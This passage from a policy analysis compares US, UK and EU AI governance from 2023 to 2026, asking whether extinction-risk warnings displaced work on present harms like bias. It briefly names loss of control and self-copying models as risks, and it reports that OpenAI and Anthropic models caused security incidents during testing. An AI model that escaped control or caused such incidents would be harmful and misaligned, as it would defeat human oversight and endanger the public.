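By July 2024 at least 57 agencies had appointed a chief AI officer, the official responsible for carrying out the memo, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. Agencies' public inventories for that year listed more than 2,000 uses of AI. The work behind those lists varied widely in quality, as Friedler and Selbst's examination of two departments shows.

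The Department of Veterans Affairs listed 229 uses of AI. Of these, 145 affected rights or safety, and the department had obtained extensions for almost all of those 145. It was thorough when it did assess a system. For a model that predicts which veterans are at risk of suicide, it reported that clinicians might rely too much on the score, that bias could lead to unfair allocation of care, and that the model's performance was getting worse.

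The Justice Department listed 240 uses of AI, 140 of them affecting rights or safety, and took no extensions. But it gave the key risks as "None" for every system in operation that it had to assess. These systems included biometric tools, a technology with well-documented bias problems, and ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system in which a study funded by the department had found risks. Enforcement was difficult, as some people had expected, because OMB's small technology office could not check thousands of systems and relied on agencies to judge their own.

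Companies' compliance is harder to judge, because developers sent their reports to the government and the order did not require anyone to publish them. The White House announced in January 2024 that the Commerce Department had begun to demand the information. That September the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but had not finished it when Biden left office.

### Revocation and the 2025 memo

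President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office (CounselStack, *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). Three days later he signed another order that required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's (Federal Register, 2025). He also gave OMB 60 days to revise its memo, but OMB took 70.

The main loss for frontier safety was the reporting duty, since no act of Congress specifically required it. The revocation also ended the instructions to departments about present harms in hiring, housing, benefits and wages, and any guidance already issued came under the review. Trump revoked Biden's orders on racial equity in the same order of 20 January. In a later order, he rejected "disparate impact", the legal theory that a practice can discriminate through its effects even if nobody intended them. Friedler and Selbst consider this theory much more important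 for biased algorithms than the rules against intentional discrimination.

The government's rules for its own AI fared better. The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) replaced the 2024 memo but kept much of its structure, merging its two categories into one, "high-impact" AI. The definition, quoted in Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*, covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety.

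| Requirement | 2024 memo | 2025 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Test before use | Yes | Yes |
| Stop using systems that do not comply | Yes | Yes |
| Offer a remedy or appeal | Yes | Yes |
| Publish an inventory of uses | Yes | Yes |
| Notify people when a decision goes against them | Yes | No |
| Maintain ways to opt out | Yes | No |
| Address discrimination | Reduce unlawful discrimination, harmful bias and losses of equity | Look for possible breaches of civil rights law and mitigate them appropriately |
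| Presume that listed uses in education qualify | Yes | No |

Agencies must also publish and explain any waivers, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. But JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* reports that they have 365 days to document compliance, which extended the deadline from December 2024 to April 2026.

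Some of the cuts may not reflect a change of policy, since the new memo is about a third shorter, at roughly 9,700 words, and merging the categories made some passages redundant. But Friedler and Selbst think the weaker language on discrimination was probably deliberate, partly because the words "equity" and "bias" no longer appear. An official who wants to do little about a biased system can now more easily argue that the mitigation was appropriate.

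The core of the memo survived largely because it did not depend on Biden's order. The laws of 2020 and 2022 still required such guidance, as did an order that Trump had signed in 2020 and neither president had revoked. Friedler and Selbst add that some of the same officials had worked on AI in earlier administrations, and that starting again would have taken a lot of work. The reporting duty for developers had much less legal support.

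Within a few months, Trump's officials ended a frontier-safety measure and weakened protections against present harms. A general wish to deregulate and hostility to equity policies explain this better than distraction by extinction risk does. There is no sign that preoccupation with rogue AI led them to cut the right to notice.

### Whether the two agendas helped each other

Biden's order shows that a government worried about dangerous frontier models could also address bias, wages and privacy. It is much weaker evidence that the worry helped the government address them. The provisions on frontier models and those on present harms had different origins and legal foundations, and mostly went to different departments. OMB's memo would probably have appeared without any warnings of extinction, because Congress had demanded it twice and the White House had announced it before the extinction statement.

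Without the order, OMB's guidance would arguably have appeared later. OMB had gone more than three years without producing the guidance that Congress wanted, then issued it exactly on the order's 150-day deadline. The order also directed OMB to draw on the Blueprint, which it might otherwise have treated as one source among several. This history fits Narayanan's later view that the safety and ethics coalitions had benefited from each other. But Friedler and Selbst attribute the White House's burst of activity in 2023 to the public attention that followed ChatGPT, which could have had the same effect without any talk of extinction.

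The order could have linked the two agendas more closely. Its definition of red-teaming includes looking for discriminatory outputs, so Biden could have made developers report on bias in the same tests that covered biological weapons. But the interim list of required results did not include bias, and developers had to report almost entirely on severe risks.

The extinction warnings could still have displaced some work on AI harms in the private sector. To show this, a critic would need to find a rule for employers, landlords or lenders that officials were preparing in 2022 and dropped after the warnings. A critic could start with the work on hiring and housing that agencies announced with the Blueprint. The order still covered both subjects a year later. It mostly instructed agencies to write guidance, but the Blueprint had not promised binding rules either.

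## The Bletchley Park summit and the UK's AI institute

Two days after Biden signed his order, the British government hosted other governments and AI companies at Bletchley Park for the first global summit on AI safety. Its approach to the summit is some of the best evidence for the distraction claim. It cited the extinction warnings when it announced the summit, and it deliberately left bias and job losses to other forums.

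### From Downing Street to Bletchley Park

On 24 May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", according to their joint statement in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). Sunak had never publicly acknowledged an existential threat from AI before, Silicon UK reported in *Downing Street Acknowledges ‘Existential’ Risk Of AI*. Six days after the meeting, the three executives signed the extinction statement.

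Sunak announced the summit on 7 June. The government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, noted that dozens of experts had warned the week before that AI might endanger humanity the way pandemics or nuclear weapons could. It also mentioned the Downing Street meeting and quoted Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, two executives who had attended, welcoming the plan. This is much stronger evidence of amplification than anything in Altman's Senate testimony, because executives had put their names to a government statement about existential threats, and a fortnight later the government cited their next warning as background to a summit.

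Other people and motives also influenced Sunak. Academics such as Geoffrey Hinton had signed the extinction statement. The government had announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April, and the taskforce already had £100 million when the executives agreed to work with it. There were commercial attractions too, since the press release advertised new London offices for OpenAI and Anthropic. In the UK government's *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), Sunak said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. A prime minister looking for a British role in AI might have chosen safety without being very frightened. The warnings therefore explain the summit's subject and timing better than Sunak's interest in AI.

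### What the government left out

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for the public, set out two priorities: misuse, such as a model helping someone carry out a biological attack or a cyberattack, and loss of control over advanced systems. The government wrote that it did not want to "minimise" misinformation, discrimination or mass automation, but thought the best places to deal with them were existing international processes, in bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, and each country's own policies. For the UK, this meant the work promised in a white paper on AI regulation.

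The narrow agenda was a choice, because the same document defined AI safety broadly, as preventing and mitigating harms including psychological or economic harm to a single person, so an unfair loan refusal would count. But the government also wanted a small meeting, with about 100 participants over two days, so it had to leave something out.

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported that several experts objected within hours of the scope's publication. Jack Stilgoe of University College London suggested that election misinformation, deepfake abuse, labour rights and privacy might be other priorities. Allan Nixon, a former special adviser to the prime minister, also found the scope too narrow, so the complaint came from outside AI ethics as well.

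On 30 October more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent Sunak an open letter. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the main British and American union federations (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*). They called the summit a closed event, too concerned with remote "existential risks" from systems whose makers now wanted to shape the rules. People were already losing jobs because of algorithms, they wrote, and lenders were profiling applicants by identity or postcode. They argued that dealing with present risks would lay the foundations for managing future ones, which they did not ask Sunak to ignore.

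The letter also accused the government of marginalising the workers and communities most affected by AI. Kate Bell of the Trades Union Congress (TUC), which helped coordinate the letter, complained that unions had no proper representation. Civil society had some involvement, which the signatories called "selective and limited". Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, had held a roundtable with civil society groups, and the government had supported four preparatory events with outside bodies, including the British Academy. But taking part in an event beforehand gave a union much less influence than a seat at the summit would have.

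### Two meanings of "existential"

On the first day, participants split into eight roundtables, four of them about risks. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) contains the summaries agreed with the chairs.

| Risk discussed | Chair | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | François-Philippe Champagne, Canadian minister | The best models make attacks slightly easier for less skilled people, and this risk will grow |
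| Unpredictable advances | Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Developers must test new models rigorously, partly because nobody can withdraw an openly released one |
| Loss of control | Josephine Teo, Singaporean minister | Current models pose no existential risk, but there is too little evidence to rule it out for future ones |
| Integration into society | Marietje Schaake, Stanford University | Known models threaten democracy, rights, fairness and equality |

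Three of the four subjects were close to existential risk, although misuse also includes smaller threats, such as a cyberattack on a hospital. The other four roundtables considered what companies, governments, the international community and scientists should do. The national policy roundtable concluded that governments should address wider harms to society as well as misuse and loss of control. None of the eight chairs worked for an AI developer, a union or a civil rights group.

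The roundtable on loss of control was fairly restrained about the danger. It was quite tough on developers, and its members thought that restrictions on some frontier development, or even a pause, might be suitable. Schaake's was the only risk roundtable to describe an "existential threat" from existing AI, by which it meant a threat to democracy, civil rights and equality. Its members mainly wanted governments to use the powers they already had, for instance by clarifying how privacy and liability rules apply to AI.

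Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, used the word in a similar way that afternoon at the American embassy in London. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), she said that cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons could endanger humanity's existence, but that other threats already "feel existential" to the people they affect. Her examples included an elderly man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and a young father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She wanted AI safety to cover the "full spectrum" of risk, from threats to individuals to threats to humanity.

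Meredith Whittaker had made much the same argument against Hinton a few months earlier. Harris, the US vice president, made it on the summit's opening day and attended the summit the next day. The alarm about extinction had given her an audience for a speech that was largely about present harms. But if "existential" covers both the end of humanity and the loss of a health plan, as it did in her speech, a government can promise to deal with existential threats without making clear which kind it means.

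### The declaration and the testing agreement

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They acknowledged that people were already using AI in housing, employment and justice, and that it posed significant risks there. They included fairness, accountability, bias mitigation and privacy among the "critically important" issues that needed attention.

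The declaration's plans were much less balanced, with an agenda only for frontier risk. The countries would build a shared scientific understanding of that risk and develop national policies, including tools for safety testing. They also agreed to support a research network on frontier safety and to meet again in 2024. They welcomed efforts in other forums on bias and rights but set no comparable programme.

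The declaration did not bind anyone on either subject. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that a smaller group of governments met ten AI companies and company divisions on the second day to discuss safety testing. Companies agreed to let government institutes test frontier models before release, but the agreement was voluntary. By May 2024, a House of Commons committee had asked the next government to name any developers that had refused, according to Wired-GOV. The summit mostly fits Ryan Calo's prediction of vague papers and workshops, though testing by a government body was more than he expected.

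### Whether a global summit should discuss only global risks

*UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the American think tank CSIS, presents the summit's scope as precise and a sensible complement to other talks. The G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI either focused on other aspects of AI or covered advanced systems along with much else. This defence is reasonable, because Britain could regulate its own laboratories perfectly and still suffer from a pathogen that someone designed with a foreign model, whereas it could restrict dismissal by algorithm in British workplaces without any other country's agreement.

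The defence doesn't fully justify the summit's balance, because some present harms cross borders too. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argues that a global safety regime could reasonably include poor labour practices in AI supply chains and the concentration of power in a few companies. A developer in California may depend on data workers in Kenya, and neither country can easily set standards for the whole arrangement. The roundtable on international action noted that a system made in one country can quickly be deployed in another, and this applies to hiring software as much as to frontier models.

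Still, the summit itself is unlikely to have displaced a discussion of bias, because without the extinction warnings it would probably not have taken place that autumn. Its scope would do more harm if ministers used "other processes" as an excuse for not acting on bias, and the best test of that is what happened to the UK's domestic process.

### Money for testing and money for regulators

The government was already cautious about regulating AI when Sunak met the executives. Its white paper, already published, relied on existing regulators to apply a set of principles without a new AI law. In a speech on 26 October 2023, Sunak defended this approach, rejecting a "rush to regulate" as a "point of principle", according to Allen & Overy's *The UK’s AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do*. He also said that discussions of existential risk should address immediate harms too, and a government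 report published for the summit covered bias and disruption to jobs.

Regulators did not receive dedicated money until February 2024. Real World Data Science's *£10m for UK regulators to ‘jumpstart’ AI capabilities* (2024) reports that they were to spend £10 million on research and practical tools for monitoring AI in sectors such as health care, finance and education. In May the Commons committee called the sum "clearly insufficient". LBC's *AI regulators in UK are ‘under-resourced’, warns science committee chairman* (2024) quotes its chair, Greg Clark, describing the regulators as "under-resourced" compared with developers.

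Dividing the money equally among 14 regulators would have given each about £714,000. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK’s unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, the committee calculated that this was roughly 0.0085 per cent of Microsoft's annual UK turnover. The committee added that austerity had already left regulators struggling to fulfil their existing duties.

The taskforce had begun with ten times as much funding, and it became the AI Safety Institute at the time of the summit. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) promised to keep funding at its 2024–25 level every year until the end of the decade if the need remained. Its later plans (DSIT, 2025) gave the institute £66 million for 2025–26 and then £60 million a year until 2029–30.

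The ten-to-one comparison is a little unfair, because the £10 million was added to the budgets of bodies that already had staff and legal powers, whereas the institute was a new organisation with no power to regulate. It would not declare models safe or take responsibility for decisions to release them. A regulator with £700,000 and the power to fine a lender might protect more people from discrimination than a much larger laboratory could.

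There is also no sign that the institute's money came from regulators. Its planned £240 million for the four years from 2026–27 is about 0.4 per cent of the department's £58.5 billion research budget for the same period. With a budget that size, ministers could probably have given regulators more than £10 million for research and tools without cutting the institute's funding. The extinction warnings help to explain the institute's large budget, but a general reluctance to regulate better explains why regulators received so little.

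### An institute that first took on bias

The institute's original remit was wider than the summit's agenda. In 2023, the department planned four areas of testing: abilities that criminals or hostile states could misuse, effects on society, the security of the models themselves, and loss of control. Effects on society included privacy harms, biased outputs and "systemic discrimination". The institute might also develop ways to check training data for bias. In a statement published by the UK Parliament that November, the government described the institute's work as covering everything from bias and misinformation to loss of control.

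The institute acted on some of this. It hired Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead its research on societal impacts, according to its 2024 progress report. In May 2024, the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding* announced grants to broaden the institute's remit to AI's effects on society as a whole. Alarm about extinction had therefore helped create a public laboratory that, for a time, also intended to study discrimination. This is the opposite of displacement, although an intention to study a harm is worth much less than a rule against it.

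The leaders of the AI Security Institute, as it is now called, mostly had different backgrounds from the people who signed the open letter. The institute reports that its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led OpenAI's governance team and also advises the prime minister on AI. Summerfield and the chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. These appointments fit the critics' complaint about who counts as an expert, but they don't show that companies control the institute, because experience of building large models is very useful for testing them.

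### The change of name

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, renamed the organisation the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, stated that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also stated that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

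Kyle maintained that the institute's work would not change. Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name better reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 plan, which included discrimination under one of its four areas of testing. But bias was only one of many subjects in that plan, so the change may have been smaller in practice than the announcement suggested.

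Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for the harms it had promised to tackle through its AI institute. Kyle answered that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The Challenge supports the development of solutions to discrimination, but neither programme replaces a regulator that can investigate complaints.

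A critic could reasonably see the renaming as displacement, since loss of control stayed in the remit and bias did not. But Kyle gave different reasons in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, where he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and argued that businesses would adopt AI, and so make the country richer, only if they could trust it. The government announced a partnership with Anthropic on public services and economic growth the same day. It may also have singled out bias and free speech to please the new American administration, which had revoked Biden's orders on racial equity less than four weeks before, though Kyle did not say so.

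In the same speech he still said that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic" and that governments must avoid it "at all costs". The extinction warnings may have contributed indirectly, because they had helped bring about an institute focused mainly on severe risk, which made it easier for a later minister to treat bias as a side issue.

The new remit also gave some present harms more attention. Kyle created a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, partly on images of child sexual abuse made with AI. He said thieves had stolen $25 million by using live deepfakes to impersonate bank officials on a video call, and stressed that such harms were happening "right now". The renaming therefore prioritised harms that a police force or an intelligence agency would recognise over those that an equality regulator would, rather than simply putting future harms ahead of present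 ones.

The institute's grants changed in a similar way. The 2024 grants were for studying AI's effects on society. After the renaming, the UK government announced a £5 million fund for research on problems such as preventing misuse and protecting critical systems from failure. It presented the fund as a way to strengthen the country's defences and remove barriers to adopting AI.

### The budget of October 2026

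By autumn 2026, ministers were treating advanced AI mainly as a matter of national defence. On 12 October, the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre jointly issued the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Later that month, the government promised the institute another £120 million, equal to two years of its planned funding. It also promised £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. A further £130 million was for cyber defence, according to Stan's *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (2026).

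Security incidents explain this spending better than talk of extinction does. Concern had grown after models from OpenAI and Anthropic caused such incidents during testing, including one in the institute's own test that July. The government also wanted growth. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presented the package as a way to spread AI's opportunities and expand British AI companies as well as to keep the country safe. Biological and cyber misuse had been on the agenda at Bletchley Park, though, and the summit's warnings may have prepared officials to take the incidents seriously. Some of the dangers that critics had called speculative in 2023, at least those involving hacking, had also become present harms by the time the package was announced.

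The government had barely changed the white paper's approach to other harms. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee, a group of MPs, warned that the government and regulators were doing too little about AI in financial services. Mortgage Solutions' *Regulators and govt are not doing enough to manage AI risks* (2026) reports the committee's view that uncertainty among firms could increase the risks to consumers. In June, more than three years after the government published the white paper's principles, a member of the House of Lords was still urging ministers to give them a basis in law, as Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026) records.

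Conservative and Labour governments were both responsible for this delay. Sunak's government took extinction warnings seriously, but it had chosen to rely on existing regulators before he publicly acknowledged an existential threat. Labour kept that approach while promising growth and dismissing "doomsayers". If the warnings had been the main obstacle to a law on AI's present harms, Labour would have had a good opportunity to pass one, since it was more interested in growth than in extinction risk.

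## The European Union's AI Act

Unlike Britain, the European Union has a general law on AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the first draft on 21 April 2021, almost two years before the pause letter. That draft shows what officials planned to do about present harms when few of them were hearing about extinction, which makes the AI Act a useful before-and-after test.

The elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, then amended the draft. They reached an informal agreement in December 2023, according to European Sources Online, and published the final Act in July 2024.

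### The draft of 2021

The European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021) regulated AI mainly by what people use it for. It banned subliminal manipulation that causes harm, harmful exploitation of people's age or disability, and social scoring by public authorities. It also banned police from using live facial recognition and similar systems in public places, except to search for victims such as missing children, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or look for suspects in certain crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years. Even for these purposes, police would normally need permission from a judge or an independent authority.

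Every use on a longer list automatically counted as "high-risk" and remained legal only under certain conditions. The list included hiring, credit scoring, decisions on public benefits and many kinds of police work. Anyone selling a system for these purposes would have to identify its foreseeable risks and keep reassessing them, train it on suitable data, document how it worked and make human oversight possible.

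The draft had no special rules for general-purpose models. It was almost entirely about present harms and the safety of products such as medical devices and machinery. Many people still found it too weak. *Artificial intelligence act*, a European Parliament briefing on the proposal, records calls for more bans, stronger enforcement and better redress.

### What governments changed before the warnings

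Governments started rewriting the draft within months. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a compromise text from that November, drew on written comments from 18 member states. It extended the ban on social scoring to companies, protected people whose social or economic situation made them vulnerable, and added insurance to the high-risk list. The Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* suggests that some of these changes may have responded to critics who thought the Commission was too soft on businesses that manipulate consumers.

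On policing, the governments moved in the opposite direction. They slightly widened the exceptions for live facial recognition and let other bodies use it on behalf of the police. They also removed crime analytics, software that searches large collections of data for hidden patterns, from the high-risk list and excluded national security from the law. Interior and justice ministers had discussed the draft that July, and a progress report from the Council of the EU (2021) describes talks about the draft's costs and its effect on police use of AI. The 2023 warnings cannot have caused these cuts, because the governments proposed them more than a year earlier.

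The same compromise exempted general-purpose AI from every requirement in the law. By December 2022, when the Council adopted its negotiating position, governments had partly reversed this exemption. They wanted some of the high-risk requirements to apply to general-purpose systems, with the details to be settled later. They had also added a filter to the high-risk list, so that a listed system would be exempt if its output was purely accessory to a decision. Ministers adopted this position six days after ChatGPT's release and before the pause letter was published. Governments were therefore already moving towards regulating general-purpose AI, and weakening some protections against present harms, before either could have affected them.

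### What Parliament and the Council agreed in 2023

In April 2023, the members leading the European Parliament's work on the Act publicly replied to the pause letter. They thought some of it alarmist, but they agreed that powerful AI needed political attention and promised rules tailored to the models behind systems like ChatGPT. Their reply is good evidence that the warnings raised officials' sense of urgency, but not that developers had this effect, since campaigners wrote the letter.

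The Parliament adopted its position on 14 June, two weeks after the extinction statement. It wanted duties for developers of general-purpose models and much stronger rules on present harms than the Commission had proposed. It voted to ban live facial recognition in public places, with no exceptions for the police, and to ban several other practices, including some kinds of predictive policing. It also wanted organisations to assess how high-risk systems would affect people's fundamental rights before using them. If alarm about the future had been displacing concern about present harms, it would likely have shown in this position, but members asked for stronger rules on both.

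The table compares the draft with the governments' early changes and the final Act.

| Subject | Draft, April 2021 | Governments' text, November 2021 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Banned for public authorities | Ban extended to companies | Banned for both |
| Live facial recognition by police in public | Banned, with three exceptions | Exceptions slightly wider | Banned, with exceptions and more safeguards |
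| Scraping photographs indiscriminately for face databases | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
| Emotion recognition at work or school | Allowed if people know about it | Allowed if people know about it | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Predicting crime from profiling alone | High-risk | High-risk | Banned |
| Crime analytics | High-risk | Removed from the list | Not on the list |
| Life and health insurance | Not on the list | Added to the list | High-risk |
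| General-purpose models | No special rules | Exempt | Duties for all, and more for the most capable |

On most of these subjects, the final Act protects people better than the draft did. The penalties are also highest for the banned practices, at up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's annual turnover. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), an analysis of the deal for national ambassadors, notes that these penalties are slightly higher than governments had wanted.

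The negotiations did weaken some protections, mostly at the governments' insistence. The Parliament lost its complete ban on live facial recognition. Police can still deploy a high-risk system urgently before anyone has assessed whether it complies, and start some real-world tests without prior authorisation. A version of the filter also survived, so a listed system is exempt from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task.

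Governments also got what the Council of the EU called a "light version" of the rights assessment. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and banks and insurers that use AI for certain decisions about customers. An ordinary private employer that screens applicants with AI does not have to do one. This is much less than the Parliament wanted, but the Commission's 2021 draft had no such assessment.

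The Act's rules on using facial recognition to search recorded footage come close to addressing the kind of arrest that Alain Vizcay Osorio alleges. Police usually need authorisation to compare footage with a database, though they can request it up to 48 hours afterwards, and the search must be linked to something specific, such as a crime or a missing person. They may not make a decision that harms someone legally based on the match alone. The 2021 draft already required at least two people to confirm a match before anyone acted on it. Negotiators added the requirements for authorisation and a specific link during talks in which general-purpose models were one of the main disputes.

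### Rules for general-purpose models

Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate others.

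Governments had wanted a threshold of 10²⁶, the same as in President Biden's executive order, while the Parliament initially wanted one below the 10²⁵ they agreed on. The Act was also stricter than Biden's order in requiring developers to reduce dangers as well as report on them, and the Commission can fine those that don't. This counts against Ryan Calo's prediction that action on extinction would be vague and cost the industry little.

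However, the industry resisted binding rules for these models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy also opposed them and proposed codes of conduct instead. France and Germany each had a promising developer to protect, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. In this case, the developers' interests lay mainly in making officials less worried about general-purpose models.

The warnings could still have weakened other protections through a trade in the final talks. Negotiators had left general-purpose models, the bans and police powers to the last session, from 6 to 8 December 2023, so the Parliament might have given up its ban on facial recognition to get rules for advanced models. The Council of the EU describes a different bargain, in which governments kept the police exceptions and in return let data protection authorities, or bodies that meet similar conditions, supervise police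 use of high-risk AI. The Council's account is not conclusive, because negotiators don't write down every trade. But governments had been defending police powers since 2021, and would probably have fought just as hard for them if the Parliament had asked for nothing on general-purpose models.

### How the Code of Practice ranked the risks

The case that talk of extinction risk distracts from present harms is stronger for the Code of Practice, which explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the Act. The Act defines systemic risk broadly enough to include large-scale harm to fundamental rights. Its introductory text mentions discrimination and disinformation as well as weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. The Act left open how much attention developers had to give each danger.

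Independent experts led the drafting of the code of practice for general-purpose AI, with about a thousand participants from companies, universities, governments and civil society. Their first draft, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination in its main list of systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, manipulation and the automation of AI research. The third draft, in March 2025, required developers to assess four risks in every case: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights had moved to a list of additional risks that developers might consider.

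Rights groups, including the European branch of the Center for Democracy and Technology, objected that this made protection of fundamental rights optional. Several members of the Parliament who had worked on the Act made a similar complaint to the Commission. They had a good argument, because the Act's definition of systemic risk refers to fundamental rights.

The experts' choice also had a reasonable legal basis. Under the same definition, a systemic risk has to be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. A model needs to be very capable to help someone design a pathogen, but even a simple program can rank job applicants unfairly. The Act also deals with biased hiring and lending through its high-risk rules. Still, if thousands of employers buy products based on the same model, a bias in that model could affect far more people than one in a single company's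 software. The high-risk rules focus on the finished product, so they are less suited to tracing the bias to the shared model.

The final Code, published in July 2025, partly met the objections. It keeps the four compulsory risks but also requires developers to look for other possible systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. Its examples include discrimination and privacy. A developer can therefore decide, after an analysis, that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model, but it must treat loss of control as one.

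| Risk | First draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control | Main list | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Manipulation | Main list | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Discrimination | Main list | Optional | Developers must consider it, then decide whether it is systemic |

Discrimination lost its place among the main risks while loss of control did not, as the distraction claim would predict. People worried about catastrophe also influenced the text. Yoshua Bengio, who signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, chaired one of the groups that wrote the safety chapter. But Marietje Schaake, who had chaired the Bletchley Park roundtable on threats to democracy and equality, chaired another. Companies also had a reason to want fewer compulsory assessments, whatever they thought about extinction. Warnings about extinction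 probably helped decide which risks companies still had to assess, but they are less likely to explain why the list had to be short.

The Code is voluntary, and signing it is only one way to comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, while Meta refused. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not the one on copyright. In at least this case, a developer found frontier-safety duties easier to accept than a rule about a present harm.

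### The digital omnibus

The Act's high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a second law postponed them six days before that date. That law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, began as a Commission proposal in November 2025. It was part of a wider programme to simplify EU rules, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*.

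| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI-generated sexual images |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) | High-risk duties for uses such as hiring, credit and policing |
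| 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

The Commission can now demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It reportedly plans to use these powers to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI. People unfairly rejected by hiring software will have to wait until at least December 2027 for the Act's main protections, although existing laws on discrimination and data protection still apply. The rule against relying on a facial recognition match alone has also been postponed.

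Some systems will be exempt for much longer, because the high-risk duties apply to older systems only if their design changes significantly after the starting date. Under the original timetable, a lender's credit-scoring program first sold in November 2027 would have had to comply from the beginning. Now it can stay on the market indefinitely without complying unless its design changes significantly, and the seller can supply new copies. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but those for private employers and lenders have no final deadline. Older general-purpose models, by contrast, must comply by August 2027 whether or not their developers change them.

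The European Parliament and Council say the omnibus does not reduce protection. This is hard to accept, given a 16-month delay that will exempt more systems. They also weakened organisations' duty to ensure that staff understand AI, which is now a duty to "support the development of AI literacy". And they shortened the public registration form for systems that escape the high-risk rules through the filter.

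But the omnibus did ban AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. A developer breaks the ban if it sells a system for that purpose, or sells one that can easily produce such images and lacks reasonable safeguards. The omnibus also let more organisations process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias, though it did not require them to look for it.

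### Why officials delayed the high-risk duties

The official explanation is mostly practical. Companies were supposed to show compliance by following technical standards, but the standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service has kept up to date, records that the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Member states had also been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the duties. The European Parliament and Council concluded that keeping the original date could raise costs significantly.

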